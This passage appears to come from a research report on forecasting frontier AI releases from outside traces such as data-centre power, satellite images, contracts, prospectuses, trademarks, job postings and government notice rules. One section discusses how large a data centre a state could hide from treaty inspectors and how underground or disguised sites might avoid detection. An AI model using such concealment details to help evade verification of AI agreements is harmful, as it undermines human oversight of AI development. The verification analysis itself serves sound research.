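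A continuous record of power use might distinguish training from serving customers better than a snapshot would. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power draw tends to rise and fall together. The power used to serve customers tends to follow their waking hours instead. But batteries can smooth out the fast swings, and an operator can fill the quiet hours with experiments. Reinforcement learning would make the two even harder to tell apart, because the model generates a lot of text during training, much as it does for customers.

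Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered whether inspectors could classify a data centre's work from outside measurements such as power consumption. They thought this "likely difficult" if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. It might still be feasible, especially if the inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what each kind of work looks like. They found it more promising to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, since training needs far more of this traffic than answering text queries. This would require physical access to the site.

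A company has less reason than a treaty violator to disguise its power use, so its work may be easier to classify. But detailed meter readings normally belong to the operator and the utility, which makes this difficult for outsiders.

Observers also may not be able to tell which company is using a data centre. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. The agreement gave Anthropic an estimated 276,000 H100-equivalents that were already running, so an analyst watching only for new construction would have missed the increase.

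### Training across several sites

The earliest-date argument works best when a run has to fit inside one site, and developers are making that less necessary. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects its Fairwater data centres in different states so they can train a model together. Epoch estimates that the Fayetteville site has 769,000 H100-equivalents and the Wisconsin site 446,000. Each has fewer than Abilene, but together they have about 1.2 million, which is more than Abilene has.

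A forecaster then has to estimate the total capacity of a developer's linked sites and how much of it is free. Each new building adds a little to that total, so no single opening shows that a run has become possible. The run could also start on the sites that are ready and add others later. The fibre links between sites matter too, and they are much harder to see from above than chillers.

Very large runs are the exception, because an analyst who tracks all of a company's sites could at least tell if it is not yet able to start one. In November 2025 Epoch calculated that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while the biggest site today, Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million. A developer planning a run that large must either wait for a bigger site or link several existing ones, which few companies have enough capacity to do.

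### Finding undisclosed sites

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows where to look. A company that sells its models has little reason to hide a data centre, but a government breaking an international agreement would have a strong reason to do so. Researchers who study how to verify such agreements have therefore asked how large a data centre could be and still stay hidden.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data centre that satellites can identify at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single test of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data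 centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

Electricity records could narrow a search, because a data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do many other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and there are factories that run around the clock. A steady 10 MW load is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

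A site large enough to train a frontier model stands out more. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 MW alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network. That is twice the power draw of the average American cryptocurrency mine. At the speed assumed above, such a site would need 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and more than nine months for 10^27.

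Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea data centre, but maintenance would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common repairs require a technician to reach the hardware. Teague and colleagues think a state would be likelier to choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

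Methods also differ in whether they can find an unknown site or only confirm a suspected one. Most of the table comes from Koopmanschap and Barten and from Epoch's account of its own work.

| Method | Search or confirm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| News, announcements, social media | Search | Depends on someone having noticed the site or announced it |
| Whistleblowers and human sources | Search | Smaller sites employ fewer people who could talk |
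| Satellite images | Both, but searching works best within a small area | Sites below about 10 MW look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity records | Search, then confirm by other means | Needs the utility's cooperation, and many other loads are similar |
| Permits | Mostly confirm | Availability varies by place |
| Drones and aircraft | Confirm | Need access to the airspace |
| Chip sales records | Neither, but they show how many chips are missing | Give an owner, seldom a location |

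Epoch has relied mostly on public information to find data centres. It learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then scanned images of the right county until it found buildings like ones it had already identified in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while looking nearby for part of Prometheus. These companies were not hiding their sites, so the finds are little evidence of how well the same approach would work against concealment.

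Chip records can also help estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect that many of the rest are traceable too. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain. A cluster that large would still be about the size of Abilene. They think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents but cannot rule it out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

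### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of how well these methods work in China, where Epoch has fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. Epoch judged the first building operational 20 months later, in June 2025, which was slightly slower than at Abilene or New Carlisle.

Much of the evidence came from small details in the images. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch used these smears to tell which cooling towers were running. In March 2026 water vapour hung over some of the first building's towers. The fourth building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it as fully operational. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.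 A fifth building followed in August.

The site now has an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Less efficient chips explain part of the gap, since Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent and Abilene about 0.8. By the same calculation as before, Horinger would take about 36 days to complete a 10^26 FLOP run and almost a year for 10^27.

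The power figure is more reliable than the computing capacity figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch cut the capacity estimate because it had changed its view of which chips were inside, which images of the roof could not have shown.

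Epoch names Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger but lists no user. An analyst can tell to within a few weeks when the fifth building began operating, but not which developer uses it or whether anyone trains models there.

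## What do contracts, company filings and job advertisements add?

In June 2026 Epoch AI's researchers found an advertisement from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, for a data centre operations job in Inner Mongolia, the region where Huawei's Horinger site is. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) does not link the job to Horinger, and Inner Mongolia is larger than France and Germany combined, so the job could be elsewhere in the region. Still, no satellite image could have connected DeepSeek with the region at all. Commercial records often supply names, prices and purposes that images lack, but they are much less useful for establishing dates.

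### Signing, delivery and first use

Three dates matter in a computing contract: when the parties sign it, when the supplier delivers the capacity, and when the developer first uses that capacity. Outsiders usually learn the signing date, sometimes learn a planned range for delivery, and rarely learn when use begins.

In April 2026 Anthropic made a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for about 3.5 GW of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. According to the investor site inter.capital, Broadcom will supply them from 2027 through 2031. On that schedule, the first chips will arrive at least eight months after the deal was signed, and the last could arrive more than five years after it. The chips must also be installed before they can be used, so they could not support a bigger training run in 2026, even though an analyst might have read the April deal as a sign of one.

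By contrast, when Anthropic signed its agreement with SpaceX in May, the chips at Colossus 1 were already running, so Anthropic could have started using them within days. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, and inter.capital reports that either side could leave at 90 days' notice. The two contracts were signed about a month apart, but this one involved almost no wait for delivery, while the other involved a wait of at least eight months. An analyst can infer little from a signing date without knowing whether the chips exist yet and who is using them now.

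It is also hard to tell what the capacity is for. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to move its work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers, so a contract for one kind of chip need not correspond to any particular training run. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion in revenue, so a good part of that computing was presumably used to serve customers.

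### What a prospectus reveals

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. SpaceX filed before Anthropic, and its May 2026 filing disclosed the terms of the Anthropic contract. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that the terms came to light there rather than in a filing by Anthropic. Suppliers' filings are therefore worth reading.

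A developer may also file confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, but the public could not read the prospectus until 26 October, 147 days later. Wehner (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted its own draft on 8 June without deciding when to list. By late October, Parekh (2026) expected that listing in 2027. News of a confidential filing suggests that a company wants to raise money, but it reveals almost nothing about the company's next model.

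Anthropic's published prospectus showed much larger computing commitments than its earlier announcements. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, written before the prospectus was published, counted more than $180 billion in those announcements. Forlini puts the total in the prospectus at $542 to $567 billion, about three times as much, although some of the contracts were new. The SpaceX deals grew from the $45 billion disclosed in May to as much as $120.5 billion by October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion. Adding the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of data centre leases to Forlini's range gives $788 to $813 billion, which may explain the difference.

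The start dates matter more to a forecaster than the totals. According to Forlini, contracts worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027, and a further $125 to $150 billion of capacity starts between 2028 and 2031. She gives 31 December 2025 as the signing date for the first group, but that is more likely an accounting cut-off, since several suppliers are unlikely to have signed on the same day. A forecaster can use these start dates to predict that Anthropic will have far more computing power in 2027 than in 2026, but the ranges are too wide to predict which quarter a training run will start in.

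A prospectus also provides evidence of capability. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a quarter of the lower total, so the later commitments depend on revenue or money it has yet to raise. He reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI faster. This is unusually direct evidence of intent, but it doesn't include a timetable.

### Capital-spending guidance

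Listed companies regularly tell investors how much they expect to spend on buildings and equipment, usually for the current or following year. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs that help predict advanced AI, because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. Those bets are on AI in general, however, and the largest spenders are cloud companies that rent much of their capacity to others.

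On 24 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would spend $60 to $65 billion that year, and predicted in the same announcement that its Llama 4 model would lead the field. The first Llama 4 models came out ten weeks later, on 5 April. Ten weeks is too short to turn a budget into working data centres, so Meta must have trained those models mostly on chips it already had, and their release shouldn't be counted as a success for spending guidance. The guidance was about computing for later models, and some of that computing, including Prometheus, has been delayed.

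### Trademark applications

OpenAI applied to register the name GPT-5 in the United States on 18 July 2023. Inquirer Technology's *GPT-5 trademark application filed recently* took this to mean that the model might appear soon. McKay's *OpenAI Files Trademark Application for GPT-5* also reported the application, but added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in June that a lot of work remained. Altman's remark was the better guide, since the register entry reproduced in *GPT-5 Trademark* gives 7 August 2025 as the date of first use, almost 25 months after the application.

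The application form, OpenAI (2023), helps explain the delay. It declares an intention to use the name, which lets a company reserve a name before it has a product. It also claims priority from an application filed in Trinidad and Tobago on 1 February 2023. Under international rules, an applicant has six months to file in other countries and keep the earlier date, and OpenAI filed on 18 July, two weeks before that period ended. The GPT-6 application in Justia's *GPT-6* follows the same pattern. OpenAI filed in Trinidad and Tobago on 5 May 2023 and in the United States on 20 October, again about two weeks before the deadline. The American dates probably reflect these filing deadlines rather than the state of the models.

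OpenAI's *Notice of Opposition* (2025), an objection to another company's attempt to register "SensorGPT" as a trademark, lists the dates for GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Gleanmark's *GPT-7 Trademark* shows the American application for GPT-7, and the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/034* (2026) includes an application for Claude Mythos.

| Name | First known application | Later US or UK application | First use or release | First application to release |
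|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 August 2020 | None needed | 28 May 2020 | Applied 68 days after first use |
| ChatGPT | 27 December 2022 | None needed | 30 November 2022 | Applied 27 days after release |
| GPT-4 | 1 February 2023 | 13 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 41 days |
| GPT-5 | 1 February 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 7 August 2025 | 30 months |
| GPT-6 | 5 May 2023 | 20 October 2023 | 3 September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 40 months |
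| GPT-7 | 20 October 2023 or earlier | None known | None by early December 2026 | More than 37 months so far |
| Claude Mythos | 27 March 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 April 2026 (restricted) | 11 days |

OpenAI's first trademark applications for GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same date, but GPT-4 came out six weeks later and GPT-5 two and a half years later. Companies apply early to get legal priority, which OpenAI relied on against "SensorGPT". OpenAI also applied for GPT-6 and GPT-7 in China, where, as the South China Morning Post noted, it offers no services. These filings revealed almost nothing, because it was already easy to guess that OpenAI would want the next numbers in its series.

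A new name is more informative. The Claude Mythos application is the one case here that might have given useful notice, because Anthropic filed it in Jamaica 11 days before announcing Mythos Preview. But companies often file first in countries whose registers are hard to search from abroad, to keep a name quiet. The British journal did not publish the application until 21 August, four and a half months after the announcement. The American application for GPT-4 came too late to help. OpenAI filed it the day before launch, and the trademark office took four days to enter the GPT-6 application in its records.

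### Job advertisements

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12 per cent of vacancies at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Most of the hiring therefore reflected a growing customer base, which one would expect whether or not a new model was about to appear.

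The advertisements were better evidence of where the companies were heading. Anthropic wanted three legal staff to negotiate data centre contracts, an engineer to direct cooling design by outside firms, and someone to manage delivery by outside partners. Denain and Hutcheson took this to mean that Anthropic was contracting for its computing infrastructure rather than building its own, and wanted staff to oversee outside partners' design and construction of data centres. Almost seven months later, around 30 September, Anthropic began signing leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings. The advertisements had pointed to this kind of arrangement, but this is one case picked with hindsight, and the computing capacity will come later still.

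Vacancies can reveal new products too. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for a camera engineer. By June it was also looking for a technician to 3D-print robot parts, according to Tremendous (2026), an investor's blog that used an AI model to go through more than 1,000 openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The device and robotics openings didn't include launch dates.

Job listings are a loose measure even of hiring. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or none, and that 20 openings could belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet. Research listings may also become a worse guide to training. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could lead companies to employ fewer human researchers. If that happens, a developer could do more training while advertising fewer research jobs.

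A few kinds of post might be specific to a launch:

- **Safety testers in one domain.** A sudden search for virologists could mean that a model has become worryingly good at biology. It could equally mean that the company wants a permanent biology team, which will test every later model as well.
- **Launch managers.** The title sounds promising, but a company that releases something every few weeks needs these people all year. A three-month contract would be more telling than a permanent job.
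- **Regional policy staff.** A post in Tokyo or Brussels more likely reflects a new office or a new law. It might precede a model's arrival in that region, but says little about when the model will first appear anywhere.

### How to test hiring as a signal

No study seems to have compared AI developers' vacancies with their release dates, so we can only guess how useful job advertisements are for forecasting releases. A fairly cheap test could use saved copies of careers pages or the commercial Lightcast database, which CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* used to measure demand for AI workers in the United States.

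Before looking at any dates, the researcher would decide which releases count as major and which job titles count as launch-specific. She would then divide several years into fortnights and separate those followed by a major release within, say, eight weeks from the rest, which form the comparison period. The likelihood ratio is the share of fortnights in the first group that had a new launch-specific vacancy, divided by the same share in the comparison period.

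Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 80 fortnights and a major release follows 20 of them. A new launch-specific job post appears in 6 of those 20 (30 per cent) and in 12 of the other 60 (20 per cent). The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so such a post would raise the chance of a release from 25 to 33 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.65 to 3.5, so even three years of data could not rule out that the posts have no predictive value. Neighbouring fortnights also resemble each other, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

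Pooling several companies would help if the researcher corrects for growth. A company that doubles its vacancies will advertise more of every kind of job, so she should count launch-specific posts as a share of all posts. Eight weeks may also be too short a window, since it takes months to recruit someone and get them working. She could try windows of three and six months, but the more windows she tries, the more likely one is to work by chance, so she would need to test the best one on releases she had set aside. The comparison period may be the hardest problem, because it will contain hardly any fortnights if every minor update counts as a release.

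### Year, quarter or month

Contracts with delivery dates are the most useful of these traces. They support forecasts of how much computing power a developer will have in a given year, and sometimes in a given quarter, if the chips are already running or an analyst can match the contract to a site under construction. Spending guidance supports yearly forecasts at best, and only for companies or the industry as a whole. Job advertisements can suggest what a company will be doing six to twelve months later, but without the test above they don't justify a likelihood ratio much above 1 as signs of a release.

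None of the traces currently supports a forecast for a particular month. The Jamaican application for Claude Mythos comes closest, but it would have helped only someone who searched that register in the last days of March and recognised the name as a model's.

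## What must developers tell governments before a release, and who can see it?

Most of the traces described so far are by-products of doing business, but a legal notice is a deliberate statement to a government, usually with a trigger and a deadline. It would be a nearly ideal signal, because it identifies the developer and the model, and a company has little reason to file one for a model it isn't making. But governments mostly keep these notices confidential, so they help forecasters who can see them far more than others.

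### The European Union's notice during training

The EU's AI Act has the earliest trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked American order. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. The developer may argue in the notice that its model, as an exception, poses no such risk.

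Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, gives the reason for the second trigger. It says, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that training takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of computing resources, so developers can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. A company that has reserved chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP knows this before the first day. On a strict reading, its two weeks to notify the Commission could start and end before training begins. The Commission would then have advance notice of a training run, which almost no public trace provides.

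A developer would gain very little time by arguing that, because plans change and runs fail, it can't know a run will pass the threshold until it does. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and a 1 GW site in about ten hours, so the notice would still be due less than three weeks after the run starts.

For the 41-day run in the earlier example (10^27 FLOP on a 1 GW site), a notice filed at the deadline would reach the Commission about 27 days before pre-training ends. Public release would follow an estimated one to three months after that, so the Commission would have about two to four months' warning of the release, which is more than it needs to check compliance at launch.

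However, developers probably have to file notices for mid-sized models as well as their best ones, because large sites pass 10^25 FLOP so quickly. A major release may not require a new notice if a newly post-trained version legally counts as the same model. Article 52 also requires no separate notice when staff start using a model, because the duty depends on training computation.

Compliance should be improving, because the European Commission can now fine developers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the meantime, its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information and held talks with developers. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026,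 with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The public sees much less than governments do. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published a list. A list that named models before release would be an excellent public signal, but the confidentiality clause gives the Commission a reason to wait.

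Another EU document, a summary of the content used to train a model, does have a public deadline. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. Developers sometimes miss this deadline. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab suggests that OpenAI may not owe a second summary if Luna is the base model for Sol. Either way, nobody could have used the document to forecast Sol's release.

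### The American order of June 2026

The United States relies on developers to give the government access to their models voluntarily. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

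News reports often simplified this. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), for example, describes vetting for up to a month before public release. In the order, the 30 days end at the restricted release, so officials may know about a model well over a month before the public can use it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days' access would still be within the terms of the order. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the full period.

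The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that developers retain control over the timing of public release. The test is also narrow, and would apparently not cover a model that was dangerously good at biology but ordinary at hacking.

Trump dropped an earlier draft of the order in May, and forecasters could confuse its terms with those now in force. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the draft proposed only voluntary sharing, as the signed order does. CSIS is probably right. Lawfare reports that opponents feared the draft's review system could become a de facto licensing regime, which would be an odd worry if testing were already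 mandatory. The longer period is more plausible, since EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* also mentions a longer timeline, which industry representatives said would slow product releases. Ninety days would have given officials up to three times as much notice as the signed order does.

### A framework only participants can read

The order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. A White House official told the news site Semafor that the agencies finished it on time. On 4 August officials went over it with invited companies, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open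 Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers, who the trusted partners are, or how long a review usually takes. Forecasters would most want to know the usual review length, because without it a leak that the NSA had received a model supports only a vague forecast of the model's release. If reviews typically lasted 20 days, the leak would suggest a restricted release about three weeks later.

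GPT-5.6 was the first large release after the order. OpenAI announced it on 26 June, before the framework existed. The company said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government beforehand, and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that statement and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The public got the model the next day. The public therefore learned of the government's involvement only on the day of the restricted release, and news of the clearance gave one day's notice of the public release.

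The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that government approval has in effect become compulsory. Its main evidence is that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the limited launch. Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so they are not independent assessments. If he is right, a developer's readiness is no longer enough to forecast a release, because officials can add a delay of unknown length. But a leaked approval would be a much stronger signal, since a developer that has waited for permission will probably launch soon after getting it.

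### CAISI's agreements and the September accord

A second American channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). WilmerHale notes that the June order added classified evaluation by national security agencies, which the earlier testing arrangements lacked. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, so the two channels may overlap.

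A forecaster can learn from news of such an agreement that the government may test the company's future models, but not when any particular test starts. An announcement about a specific model would be much more useful, but developers and officials have little reason to make one before launch.

The White House made another agreement with developers in September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord whose signatories included the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. None of these steps involves giving notice of a release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports a deadline of 31 December for hiring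 the auditors. The auditors may learn of unreleased models through their work, but they would presumably have to keep what they learned confidential.

### What the states require

States have continued to pass their own laws, although the law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Starting such a run doesn't oblige a developer to tell anyone. The main public duty is to publish a transparency report, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, before or when the developer deploys a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Because developers can wait until launch to publish the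 report, the law guarantees the public no advance notice.

The report could still help forecast staged releases. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release to customers therefore seems to count, so the report would appear then, possibly weeks before the public release.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. On a three-month schedule, a developer could release a model before the next summary is due. If Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use had begun at a random point in a three-month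 cycle, there would have been a little less than a 50% chance that the state received the next summary before the restricted release.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident report could reveal an unreleased model to officials, but only after something had gone wrong.

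New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that the state has already opened registration for them. A registration shows that a company is large enough for the law to apply, which is usually already known. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could learn a good deal about internal models, but the date of the audit has no particular connection with a launch.

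| Disclosure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 52 notice | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows it will | Two weeks | European Commission | A list of models, with no publication deadline |
| EU training-content summary | Model goes on the EU market | The same day | The public | The summary, at release or later |
| Access under the US order | Model counts as a "covered frontier model" | None (voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners) | Federal agencies | Whatever the developer or a leak reveals |
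| CAISI evaluation | Agreement with the developer | Before release | CAISI | News of the agreement |
| California transparency report | Deployment to a third party | The same day | The public | The report, usually at release |
| California internal-use summary | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| California and New York incident reports | Critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | State agencies | Little or nothing at the time |

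### What the notice is worth to an official and to the public

For an official at the AI Office, an Article 52 notice is very strong evidence that a large training run has begun or soon will. If most developers comply, a notice is very likely when there is such a run and very unlikely otherwise, so the likelihood ratio could easily be 20 or more. With a ratio of 20, an official who had put the chance of a large run by a particular developer that month at 20 per cent should raise it to 83 per cent.

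The notice is weaker evidence of a public release, because the developer might keep the model internal or abandon it. It also may not include a launch date, since Article 52 requires only the information showing that the model met the condition. American officials usually learn of a model later but should be able to estimate its release date better, because their access period ends at a planned release to partners. An official with both pieces of information could probably forecast many releases to within a few weeks. But Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access under the American framework, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

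The public doesn't see these notices, so the public record looks the same whether or not a developer has filed. Outsiders therefore can't conclude anything from the absence of a notice, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Leaks are the exception, and they may become more common as more officials, partners and auditors learn of each model. The order also provides for nondisclosure requirements, which may prevent the people with the strongest warning from passing it on. A hospital or bank that is not a trusted partner may hear nothing, even if it has weaknesses that the model could exploit.

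### Could governments publish a later or vaguer notice?

Developers have good reasons for wanting confidentiality. WilmerHale expects them to negotiate over trade secrets, the handling of model weights (the finished model's parameters) and who receives access. A public notice could alert competitors to a new training run, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. It could also alert thieves that there will soon be valuable weights to steal. If the notice included a planned launch date, the developer might feel pressure to meet it even if safety tests needed more time.

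Most recent criticism in the United States is about the secrecy of the rules, not the secrecy of individual notices. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from left and right that wants the government to publish the framework, which most open-source developers did not get to preview. Nolan (2026), in a *Fortune* newsletter, reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The government could publish most of the framework without revealing that any particular model exists. This would mainly help smaller companies, but forecasters would also learn how long reviews are supposed to take.

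Publishing the notices themselves is harder to justify, although a delay would remove much of the harm. In the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP run on a 1 GW site, the Commission receives the notice by about day 14, pre-training ends on about day 41, and public release follows between about day 70 and day 130. If the Commission published the notice after 30 days, rivals would learn of the run just after pre-training had ended, too late to start a matching run at the same time. The public would still have roughly 4 to 12 weeks' notice of the release, about what cyber defenders need to patch their most exposed systems. With a 90-day delay, the notice could appear anywhere from about four weeks before the release to five weeks after it. A 30-day delay is much more useful, but it leaves the developer more exposed because the notice would appear when the weights already exist and the model is not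 yet on sale.

The Commission could instead publish only the number of notices it received each quarter. Suppose six similar developers each file in half of all quarters, and at most once a quarter. If the count is three, an outsider learns nothing new about any one of them, because each still has a 50 per cent chance of having filed. If the count is five, that chance rises to five in six, or 83 per cent. Quarterly totals would therefore reveal little about individual developers in an ordinary quarter, but much more in a very busy or very quiet one. They would be more useful for tracking the industry's pace than for predicting a particular launch.

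## Do outside testing and traces in products show that a release is near?

Governments may keep their notices confidential, but many other people have to handle a new model in the weeks before its release. Testers need accounts so they can attack it, cloud companies have to list it in their catalogues, and programmers write its name into menus and settings. Some of this is visible from outside, and the people behind a handful of websites and social media accounts look for it every day. These traces usually appear much closer to a release than building permits or contracts do, but they are easy to misread, and the people who publish them seldom count the ones that led to nothing.

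### How developers organise outside testing

Developers give much of their outside testing to invited red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Red teams get access under a temporary name and usually have to keep the test secret, so outsiders learn of it only through leaks. On 3 June 2026 the name claude-oceanus-v1-p appeared in the Claude Console, the site where programmers manage their use of Anthropic's models. TestingCatalog (2026), a website that tracks unreleased AI products, reported that red teamers got access at about the same time. Cyber Security News (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing*, added that the model had surfaced through unauthorised resellers. Anthropic had confirmed none of this when VPN Central published *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions*, which warned that a name in a console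 does not prove a model is final or meant for the public.

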